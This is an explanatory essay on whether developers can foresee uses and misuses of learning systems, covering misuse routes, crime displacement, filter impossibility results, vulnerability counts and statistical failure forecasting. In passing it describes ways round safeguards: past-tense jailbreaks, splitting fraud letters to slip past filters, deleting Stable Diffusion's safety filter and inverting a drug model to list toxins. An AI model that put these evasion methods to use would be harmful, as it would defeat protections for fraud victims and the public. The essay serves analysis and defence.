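# Whether developers can foresee every use and misuse of a learning system

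## What it means to foresee a use or a misuse

A learning system, such as a spam filter, credit-scoring model or chatbot, is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Regulators and customers increasingly expect developers to work out, before release, where others will run these systems and how others will abuse them. European Union law contains the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Researchers disagree about how much of this anyone can foresee. They also disagree about whether people give up or carry on by other means when a developer foresees an abuse and blocks it.

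### Why a general-purpose model has no list of uses

An engineer can find out how a payroll program will handle an unusual payslip by reading its code, because somebody wrote down the steps for deducting tax. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, doesn't produce written steps that an engineer can read. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of connected nodes processes a very large number of examples, and how an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the output is wrong, to improve the next attempt. Nobody specifies the patterns that result, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

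Developers can still foresee a system's uses despite that opacity. A bank's credit-scoring model is a learning system, and its developer knows what it is for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why such systems are comparatively easy to check. The developer has a defined task and range of inputs, and tests the model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes in data held back from training.

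General-purpose models have no fixed task; the user sets one by typing a request. Their developers train them mostly to predict missing words in huge quantities of text, and through this training the models learn to translate a letter or repair a computer program without anyone having set that as a goal. Other companies can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), and the original developer may not know that they did so or why. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

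The line between narrow and general systems is less firm than this suggests, because a system built for one purpose can sometimes be used for another. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that normally penalized molecules it predicted to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. Within hours, on a six-year-old laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of known chemical weapons.

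### The setting a system runs in

A system's deployment context is its users, tasks, tools, surroundings and period of use after release. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. If a translation model gets a word wrong, the mistake does little damage on a menu for tourists but is a serious problem on a hospital consent form. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that a model that appears fair in one use may cause discriminatory harm in another, depending on the population it affects, the decision at stake and how an organisation has built it into other systems.

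What a system can be used for depends on its tools as much as on its users. An affordance is something a deployed system can do because of its tools, permissions or connections. With access to an email account, the translation model can send messages as well as translate them, without being retrained. For this reason, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), evidence from one configuration may leave important questions open about another. The inputs a system receives in use can also differ from those in its training or testing, which engineers call distribution shift. For example, a model that did well on newspaper prose may start to receive teenagers' slang.

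### Misuse and its routes

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They concede that the word is contentious and political, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the condition that the user must act against the developer's intent. A customer who uses a product such as DeepNude, an application built to remove the clothes from photographs of people, for its intended purpose therefore commits misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition but not under Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's narrower definition is usually the relevant one for questions of foresight, because developers already know about the harms they design a product to cause.

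The wording of a request seldom shows whether it is misuse. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. A thief might ask that, but so might a security professional looking for weak points to repair. The developer often lacks the context to tell them apart.

A misuse route is a particular way of getting a harmful result, made up of a system, a method of access and a technique. For example, one person might use an ordinary account on a commercial chatbot to get a phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password. The technique could be a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. (A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output, banning an account or limiting who has access.) Another person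 might get the same email from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. That person would need no jailbreak if someone had already removed the model's tendency to refuse.

Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, listed the broad options for someone who wants to misuse a model: use one without adequate safeguards, get round the safeguards of one that has them, take an open-source model, or use one that has been leaked or stolen. Many alternative models are available. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) reports more than 1.7 million customised models on the hosting site Hugging Face, though this figure doesn't show how many are used for crime.

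### Three levels of foresight

Suppose a company is about to release a translation app that runs on a general-purpose language model. Its staff list what could go wrong.

Somebody suggests fraud within the first few minutes, because criminals could use the app to write fluently to victims abroad whose languages they do not speak. This is foresight of a kind of harm, and it takes no special skill. Maham and Küspert's 2023 map of risks already included fraud that AI makes more convincing, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for translation and scam scripts.

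The staff can foresee the fraud without foreseeing how it will happen. They might guess that a gang will open free accounts and paste in love letters for lonely people on dating sites, so they build a filter for love letters that ask for money. But the real gang splits each letter into single sentences and translates them one by one. No sentence mentions both love and money, so the filter doesn't catch them.

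The last thing to foresee is the specific instance, such as one account translating forty sentences on a Tuesday in March and a retired teacher in Leipzig sending a stranger €9,000. No one at the company could have predicted those details.

Developers can mostly foresee the kinds of harm that misuse might cause, at least where the harm is an old one such as fraud, but they cannot rely on a list of known crimes to cover crimes that do not exist yet. They cannot foresee individual instances of misuse. At most, they can hope to estimate a rate, as a fire insurer expects a certain number of claims without knowing which houses will burn.

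The real disagreement is about routes. Wang and colleagues observe that specific outcomes are probably unforeseeable even when a developer can predict the general domain of use. Bengio and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The developers surely expected people to reword their requests, but they evidently had not prepared for that rewording. A route can be described in more or less detail ("by rewording", "by rewording in the past tense", "with these eleven words"), and the more detailed the description, the less likely it is that a developer foresaw it. People who disagree about whether a developer should have foreseen an abuse are often describing it at different levels of detail.

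Some safeguards don't need foresight at every level. A model that has learned to refuse help with fraud in general might stop a gang whose method nobody predicted, while a filter for one known jailbreak stops only that jailbreak and close variants. Anderljung and Hazell suggest watching for users whose output repeatedly looks inappropriate, which would catch the Leipzig account late, but without anyone having to imagine it beforehand.

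### Displacement, diffusion and net effect

If the translation company improves its filter, the gang has to do something else. Criminologists have studied this situation for half a century, mostly with burglars and car thieves. Displacement is the part of a blocked activity that continues by another route, place, time, target or method. Thomas Reppetto published the classic list of types in *Crime & Delinquency* in 1976. The table below uses the version in *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and the right-hand column applies it to the invented gang.

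| Type | What offenders change | The translation gang |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time at which they act | Waits until the company loosens an over-strict filter |
| Spatial | The location | Opens accounts with a rival service |
| Target | The type of victim or object | Leaves dating sites alone and writes to small firms |
| Tactical | The method | Submits one harmless-looking sentence at a time |
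| Offence | The form of crime | Drops romance fraud and takes up blackmail |

Several types of displacement can occur at once. Hesseling, in *Displacement*, a review of 55 studies for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, gives the example of a burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood, adopts new tactics and works at a different hour. A switch from one AI model to another is similarly hard to classify, because it resembles both a change of location and a change of method. A developer who bans accounts faces both displacement and replacement, which the police guide treats separately. If officers arrest a drug dealer and a newcomer takes over the corner, that is replacement, because no offender has changed behaviour.

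A measure sometimes has the opposite effect to displacement and reduces crime beyond the places, people, offences or periods it targets. Clarke and Weisburd proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for this in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). After one university installed a security camera, thefts and vandalism in its car parks fell from 138 in a year to 65, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that incidents declined just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that such results may come from deterrence, where offenders overestimate the risk of arrest, or discouragement, where they conclude that the reward no longer justifies the effort. A fraudster who loses one account and assumes that every AI company is now watching would be an example of deterrence.

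The net effect is what remains after counting everything:

net reduction in harm = reduction at the blocked route − harm displaced elsewhere + reduction through diffusion

The police guide gives an example in which crimes fall by 100 in a target area but rise by 50 in a neighbouring area because of displacement, for a net reduction of 50. In a similar hypothetical case, the translation company's new filter cuts fraudulent messages on its app from 1,000 a month to 200. Gangs write 500 of the missing 800 with other tools, and some nervous fraudsters elsewhere send 50 fewer. The net reduction is 350 messages a month, less than half of the 800 shown in the company's records.

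The number of messages is only a proxy for harm. If the other tools produce clumsy German and fewer people reply, the harm falls by more than the count indicates, and criminologists would call that displacement benign. Displacement is malign if it makes matters worse, for instance because the gang moves to an unmonitored model that will also write malware for it.

### Why fewer blocked attempts may not mean less harm

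Companies can count the misuse attempts their safeguards block, but a falling count does not necessarily mean there are fewer attempts. The count is the number of attempts multiplied by the share the safeguards recognise, so it can fall because fraudsters give up or because they learn a jailbreak that the safeguards miss.

Even if attempts to misuse one system really do fall, people may have moved to other systems. Britain made steering-column locks compulsory on new cars at the start of the 1970s. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars fell from 20.9 per cent of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without locks. Someone who looked only at new cars would have wrongly concluded that the locks had reduced car theft overall. The guide calls this one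 of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gain, at least in the short run, so this outcome is possible but not typical.

FAR.AI, which tests the safeguards of AI models, notes in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that people refused by one model could try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) expected developers to lose sight of much of this misuse within a year, as malicious actors began to run models on their own machines. OpenAI was still finding cases to publish in February 2026, so developers could still see some misuse, but their records cannot show how much they miss.

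Looking everywhere else for the missing activity doesn't fully solve the problem either. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who says that if burglars switched to a mix of robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, the change would be lost in the normal variation of each crime, and "even total displacement would be undetectable". Hesseling warns of the opposite mistake. When crime rises in a neighbouring area, researchers tend to blame the prevention project, though the cause may be a general trend or a change in the local population.

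### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical arguments can prove that a guarantee is impossible, or possible under stated assumptions, but they do not show how often this matters in practice. Statistical forecasts from test samples can estimate the rate of a rare failure, for example, and the estimate holds as long as future inputs resemble the sample. An adaptive attacker, who studies a safeguard and changes method in response, deliberately looks for inputs unlike those in the sample.

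The most direct test of foresight is to compare what developers wrote before release with what happened afterwards, provided that they published their expectations and made them specific enough to be wrong. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, can prove that a weakness exists, but testers who find none may have missed one, and the results do not measure harm in the world.

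Studies of crime prevention and of bans on online platforms can measure displacement by comparing places or communities before and after a change. They are weaker evidence about AI because they apply to it only by analogy. A burglar who moves to an unfamiliar district takes on effort and risk that someone who opens a second chatbot may not.

Records of actual AI misuse prove, without relying on analogy, that particular kinds of misuse are possible, but the records are patchy. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are remains limited, and *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) notes that incident reports rarely specify which models the offenders used or how existing defences performed. Legal standards provide a different kind of evidence, showing which harms a legislature or a court expects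 a developer to have foreseen, whether or not any developer did.

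## Arguments about whether complete foresight is possible

A developer with complete foresight could list, before release, every setting in which a system will run and every way people will misuse it. Arguments that nobody can do this for a general-purpose model vary in strength. Some of them concern a different problem, that a developer can foresee a misuse and still be unable to recognise it when it happens.

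### Abilities that nobody has asked for

Developers can predict a model's average error very accurately using scaling laws, which are formulas for how that error falls as they add computing power, training data and parameters (weights). Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that companies can plan investments around these formulas, but that an average reveals little about any one ability. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with under 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. Testing only the small versions would have given little reason to expect the large one to add.

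Even if every ability grew smoothly, developers could not test everything users might type. A twenty-word request drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10^80 forms, and although most are gibberish, the rest are still too many to test. A model may therefore have an ability for months before anyone types the request that reveals it. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Its makers had fine-tuned the model for the game, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

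The same researchers also tested a use that they thought nobody should attempt. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend, a task the models were not built for. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program designed to predict reoffending. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

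The experiment is evidence that a harmful ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. But the researchers found it because they started from a known worry about software in criminal justice. Testers can therefore use a list of familiar harms to find abilities that nobody intended. We can't tell from the number of possible inputs how many of the unchecked ones would do serious damage, which is a question for statistics.

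### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour

The developer of a narrow system seems better placed, because it can compare the system's predictions with recorded outcomes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how this comparison can fail to distinguish between models. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different models that score equally well on data held back from training. Which of these models the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

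D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with epidemic forecasting. In a standard model of an epidemic, early infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal the difference between the two terms but neither term separately. Suppose infections are growing at 0.2 a day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. The two versions agree about the past, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. With their own choice of values, D'Amour and colleagues got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

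They then looked for the same effect in working systems. They trained 50 copies of a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. On the usual test the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated pictures. A larger and more accurate type of model did better on the pixelated pictures, but its copies also differed much more on those than on clean ones.

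Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard scores to choose among the ten.

Underspecification is a separate problem from distribution shift, which is a mismatch between training and use. If distribution shift were the only problem, identically trained copies of a system would share the same defects, and what a developer learned from one copy would apply to the rest. Because the copies differ, a developer who retrains a system has to test the new version, even if the data and code are the same.

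To address underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under particular conditions that matter in use. A clinic that knows which camera it will use can run such a test. Underspecification therefore does not rule out foresight, but someone must name the conditions in advance. Engineers who work on self-driving cars are used to doing this. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that traditional safety engineers assess a car for a stated range of road layouts, speed limits and weather, whereas people who work on the safety of large language models typically consider matters beyond any specific application. Stress tests help chatbot developers much less, because the developers don't know which conditions to name.

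### Harm that lies outside the request

Foreseeing phishing in every detail, down to the wording of the emails, may not help a developer prevent it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, explain why in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment. Honest colleagues send each other such emails every day. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a developer can only make a model refuse to write phishing emails by making it refuse to write emails at all.

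Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to propaganda. Even if a model refused every request for false statements, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much as false information to make people hesitant about vaccines.

Both examples could occur even if the developer had imagined them in advance. In the phishing case, the developer already knows the kind of harm and how it could happen, and more foresight would not provide the missing context.

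The argument has exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is objectionable however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They originally included nonconsensual sexual images of adults in this group, but corrected the essay after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. Many developers nevertheless refuse all requests for nude images, because losing the legitimate ones does little harm to their products. By contrast, no company could sell a writing assistant that refused to write emails. Missing context therefore matters most where the harmless requests in a category are too valuable to give up.

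Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that training models to refuse is useless. They mainly propose putting most defences where attackers use what a model has written. An email scanner or a list of dangerous web addresses works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

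Some of the missing context also becomes available later. An investigator who reviews an account can read hundreds of requests together, and may be able to match them to an attack that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging each request as it arrives. An AI agent that writes a phishing email, builds the fake login page and sends the message has also handled most of the evidence, so its developer has more information to judge by. The attacker can respond by dividing the work between several systems.

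### A theorem about filters

Companies often use a filter to block harmful prompts before they reach a model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that when one filter fails, a better one will not always succeed.

Their main theorem concerns filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. They reason that a filter is only worth having if it needs less computing power than the model, because a company with an equally powerful filter could use that in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe. Roughly, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that there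 are puzzles nobody can solve in much less than a set amount of computing time, which cryptographers have long assumed.

For such a model, foresight would not help the filter's designer. The filter would miss harmful prompts even if the designer knew they were coming and had trained it on real-world data and the model's own responses.

The theorem establishes only that at least one such model exists for each source of innocent prompts, not that any model on sale is like this. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings when it is in use. The theorem does not cover developers who train the model itself to refuse, monitor its internal computations, or are willing to spend as much computing time checking a prompt as answering it.

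Ball and colleagues prove a related result about filters that check a model's answers, which holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that would cut costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They note that if the harm were easy to spot, building the filter would be trivial.

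Defenders of contrived examples point to the history of computer security. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a type of flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a good reason to take odd-looking proofs seriously, but one case does not show how often such flaws matter in practice. An external filter that uses little computing power cannot protect every possible model, and experiments are needed to find out how well a particular filter protects a particular model.

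### Controls that work without a list of routes

One reply to all these arguments is that a developer or a government may not need to know the routes to harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone obtains the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A control at any link can reduce the harm, and some of these controls work regardless of what happened earlier in the chain.

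Toxic chemicals are their best example. The drug discovery program that listed 40,000 toxins could not mix any of them. Export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict prohibited chemicals and their ingredients more than information about how to make them, so they apply equally to a chemist who uses a textbook, a chatbot or a jailbreak that nobody has discovered yet. Similarly, a propagandist with an endless supply of text still needs social media accounts that look genuine, and a platform can make those harder to get by asking for identification or charging a small fee. AI companies can also restrict who uses their models, for instance by checking new customers against lists of known scammers.

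Such controls still depend on the prediction that offenders cannot do without the controlled step. If a chemist finds a way to make the same poison from unrestricted ingredients, the export control fails. But one claim about chemistry is easier to check than a list of every prompt that might produce a recipe. The approach is less promising for crimes that need no scarce ingredient, such as phishing, which requires an email account and a web page, both of which are cheap.

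Restrictions also burden people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and warn that a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They would restrict capabilities only when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and a well-targeted restriction is available. Limits on access also stop working once the developer no longer controls it. People could download early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

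### Few routes or many

Most developers try to block particular routes to misuse, usually after someone has found them. How much this helps depends on how many routes remain. Computer security specialists have argued for over twenty years about the equivalent question of whether vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in, are sparse or dense.

Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, argued that removing one software flaw from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand "has no detectable value". He believed that flaws were scarce enough to be worth eliminating. He proposed that the American government offer ten times any competing bid for every newly discovered flaw and publish them all, so that software companies could repair them and hostile states' stockpiles of flaws would become worthless. He conceded that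 if flaws were plentiful, the plan would only raise costs for software companies and taxpayers.

Ten years earlier, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had questioned whether finding flaws did any measurable good. Publishing a flaw along with its repair has a cost, because attackers learn about it and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the repair. Call this cost C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet and no attacker ever discovers the flaw, there is no cost. If an attacker does discover it, there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, and then the public attacks follow anyway. With p as the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, publishing reduces the expected damage only if

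p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if public attacks would cause losses of 100 and secret ones 25, p has to be above 80%. The more flaws a program has, the less likely an attacker is to come across the one a researcher has found. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws, which should make new discoveries in a given version of a program rarer over time. The data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. This does not show that the supply is endless, because slow depletion would be hard to detect in such data.

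Evidence is mixed on how often separate searchers find the same software flaw. The Cipher Brief's *The zero day dilemma* reports a study by the think tank RAND in which outsiders found only 5.7% of a set of secret flaws within a year. But Schneier's *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) notes that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Independent searchers may well look in the same places at the same time, for example because a new tool has just appeared.

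Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly spread, with some much easier to find than others. He argued that programmers could still make software considerably safer by using tools and habits that eliminate whole classes of flaw. Miller (2004) had made a similar reply to Rescorla on a mailing list, arguing that developers who treat each bug as an isolated defect may get nowhere, but those who look for the type of mistake behind it will do better. If 6,000 flaws come from six types of mistake, removing one type helps as much as removing one flaw in Geer's example of six. For an AI developer, the equivalent of removing a type is general refusal training rather than a filter for one known jailbreak.

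Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) proposed, as a compromise, that researchers can make one program secure by studying it intensively, because its flaws are sparse, but that programmers elsewhere write new code faster than anyone can check it. AI companies also keep creating more to check by releasing new models and connecting old ones to new tools.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, takes the most pessimistic position and bases it on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing. The theorem implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being free of security flaws. Spring concludes that undiscovered flaws are practically unlimited, and recommends that organisations concentrate on distributing repairs quickly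 and building systems that can survive an attack. The conclusion may not follow from the theorem, because the lack of a universal method for finding flaws does not mean that each program has an endless supply of them. Engineers can also sometimes prove specific properties of specific programs, as Spring accepts.

AI has recently given the optimists new evidence. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 included repairs for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all. But two versions earlier, a search with a weaker Anthropic model had led to 22 repairs. The twelvefold increase suggests that when searchers stop finding flaws, there may still be flaws their tools can't detect. Mozilla's claim would gain support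 if stronger models later searched the same code and found very little.

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin explains why better searching could help defenders. When skilled labour was scarce, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the world's software, and critical flaws remained abundant. AI allows a much more thorough search. Chauvin expects this to favour defence in the long run, but expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because repairs take time to reach users.

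A browser is an easier case than a chatbot because Mozilla has a fixed body of code to search and can change any line of it. A chatbot's users can reword a request indefinitely, and some misuse runs through other companies' models, which the chatbot's developer cannot repair. The developer may still be able to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, which was Mozilla's earlier aim, when removing every flaw seemed unrealistic.

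### Displacement to the cheapest remaining route

A simple model of displacement can show the effect of closing a route. In the model, 100 people want the same harmful result. One values it at 1, the next at 2, and so on up to 100. Three routes lead to it, with difficulties of 10, 40 and 70, where difficulty combines money, effort and risk. Each person considers the least difficult open route and uses it only if they value the result at more than the route's difficulty.

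At first, the 90 people who value the result at 11 or more all use the route that costs 10. If a developer closes that route, the cheapest one left costs 40, and only 60 people still find it worthwhile. The closure deters 30 people and displaces 60. The developer's own records show a fall from 90 cases to none, although two-thirds of the activity continues elsewhere.

Now suppose the second route costs 12 instead of 40. After the developer closes the first route, 88 people still act. The same safeguard works just as well but deters only two people.

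| Costs of the open routes | Acting before | Acting after the cheapest closes | Deterred | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 70 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 10, 12, 70 | 90 | 88 | 2 | 88 |
| 10, 70 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Displacement therefore depends on the cost of the next-best route. The last row of the table shows what happens if someone has already closed the route that costs 40. Nobody was using that route, so closing it would have had no visible effect at the time, and an evaluator might have called the effort a waste. But having closed it doubles the number of people deterred when the cheapest route closes.

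The model also shows more precisely how much foresight a developer needs. Suppose a developer knows about the routes that take 10, 40 and 70 units of effort, but has overlooked one that takes 12. The developer will expect closing the first route to deter 30 people, but it will deter only two. If the overlooked route takes 60 units, the forecast for the first closure is exactly right. Gaps in a developer's list therefore do the most damage when the missing routes take little effort to use. Testers often find such routes easily, but a technique that took an expert weeks to discover can take everyone else almost no effort once the expert publishes it.

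The same framework applies to the debate about whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they were dense, with a route at every even-numbered cost from 10 upwards, a developer would have to close fifteen routes to deter the 30 people whom a single closure deterred in the first example. A single control on a step that all the routes share could deter the same 30 people by adding 30 to the cost of each route, but it would also add 30 to the cost for legitimate users who need that step.

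The number of people who give up may overstate the benefit, because they are the ones who cared least. If the harm each person does is proportional to the value they place on the result, total harm in the first example falls by only about 15%, from 4,995 units to 4,230, even though a third of the people have stopped.

The model may overstate displacement for two reasons. First, it assumes that people know every route and what each one requires, that these requirements are the same for everyone, and that every route gives an equally good result. Real people differ, and someone who has used one chatbot for a year may not know where else to go. Second, the model leaves out diffusion of benefits, because nobody in it gives up out of an exaggerated fear of being caught.

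The same calculation applies in reverse when a company releases a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and non-AI technology. If the cheapest existing route costs 40, a new model that offers one at 50 attracts nobody, while a model that offers one at 10 brings in 30 more people. In 2024 they reported that the marginal risk from open models was substantial for intimate images made without consent but low for the automated discovery of software flaws. An AI model has since found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, so the costs behind their judgement on software flaws need estimating again. A developer can estimate the cost of a route through its own product by trying to break it. But the next-best route may run through a competitor's product or a model on someone's laptop, and its cost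 can fall without the developer noticing.

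## Forecasting failures from test samples

A developer cannot try every request that users might type, but it can try a sample and estimate how often a system will fail on the rest. Drug companies have the same problem, because a trial includes a few thousand patients and doctors may later prescribe the drug to millions. Statistical forecasts appeal to people worried about misuse because nobody has to imagine the particular prompt that will cause a failure. But the forecasts only work if the sample resembles the requests that users later type.

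### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a company sends 3,000 requests to a chatbot and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers may still be above zero. If that rate is p, and each request is an independent draw from the requests that users will make, the chance of getting through n requests without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The rule of three looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. If (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, then n × log(1 − p) equals log 0.05, which is about −3 (all logarithms here are natural ones). For small values of p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

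p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A company that tests 3,000 requests and sees no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 60 of the company's 3,000 requests were in Polish, the bound for Polish is 3/60, or 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises readers who see a treatment reported as harmless to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the company's grading software recognises only half of all harmful answers, the upper bound doubles.

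Very rare failures can escape even a large test. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10 million conversations, and its developer replays 1 million conversations before release. The chance that the test contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10 million conversations, and its developer tests it on a million. The developer will probably see no failures, yet about 100 of the next billion conversations with users will contain the advice. A million test conversations without a failure support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million, which would allow 3,000 cases in a billion. To lower that bound to one in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million test conversations without a failure.

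### Kinds of behaviour that have not appeared yet

The rule of three works only for failures that a tester can recognise and count. Developers also want to know how much behaviour of other kinds they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

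If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, including only one specimen from each of 20 species, there is roughly a 2% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. If every species in the catch had appeared many times, a new one would be unlikely.

*STADS* (Böhme 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer on software that reads image files and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63,600,000, or about seven in a million, which meant a new path roughly every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once. The next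 new path would now take about 15 minutes, and a tester might reasonably stop. Since an input that crashed the program in a new way would count as a new species, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals such a crash.

The translation company from the earlier examples could do something similar. Suppose its staff sort 20,000 conversations by what the user is trying to do, and find 40 uses that occur only once. About 0.2% of future conversations should then involve a use the staff have not seen, or about 2,000 a month if the app handles a million conversations a month. The staff would know roughly how common these unforeseen uses are, but not what they are or whether any are harmful.

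The estimate covers only what the search could find. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts them to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. That condition can quickly stop holding, as Mozilla learned when a stronger AI model found many more flaws in Firefox than a weaker one had.

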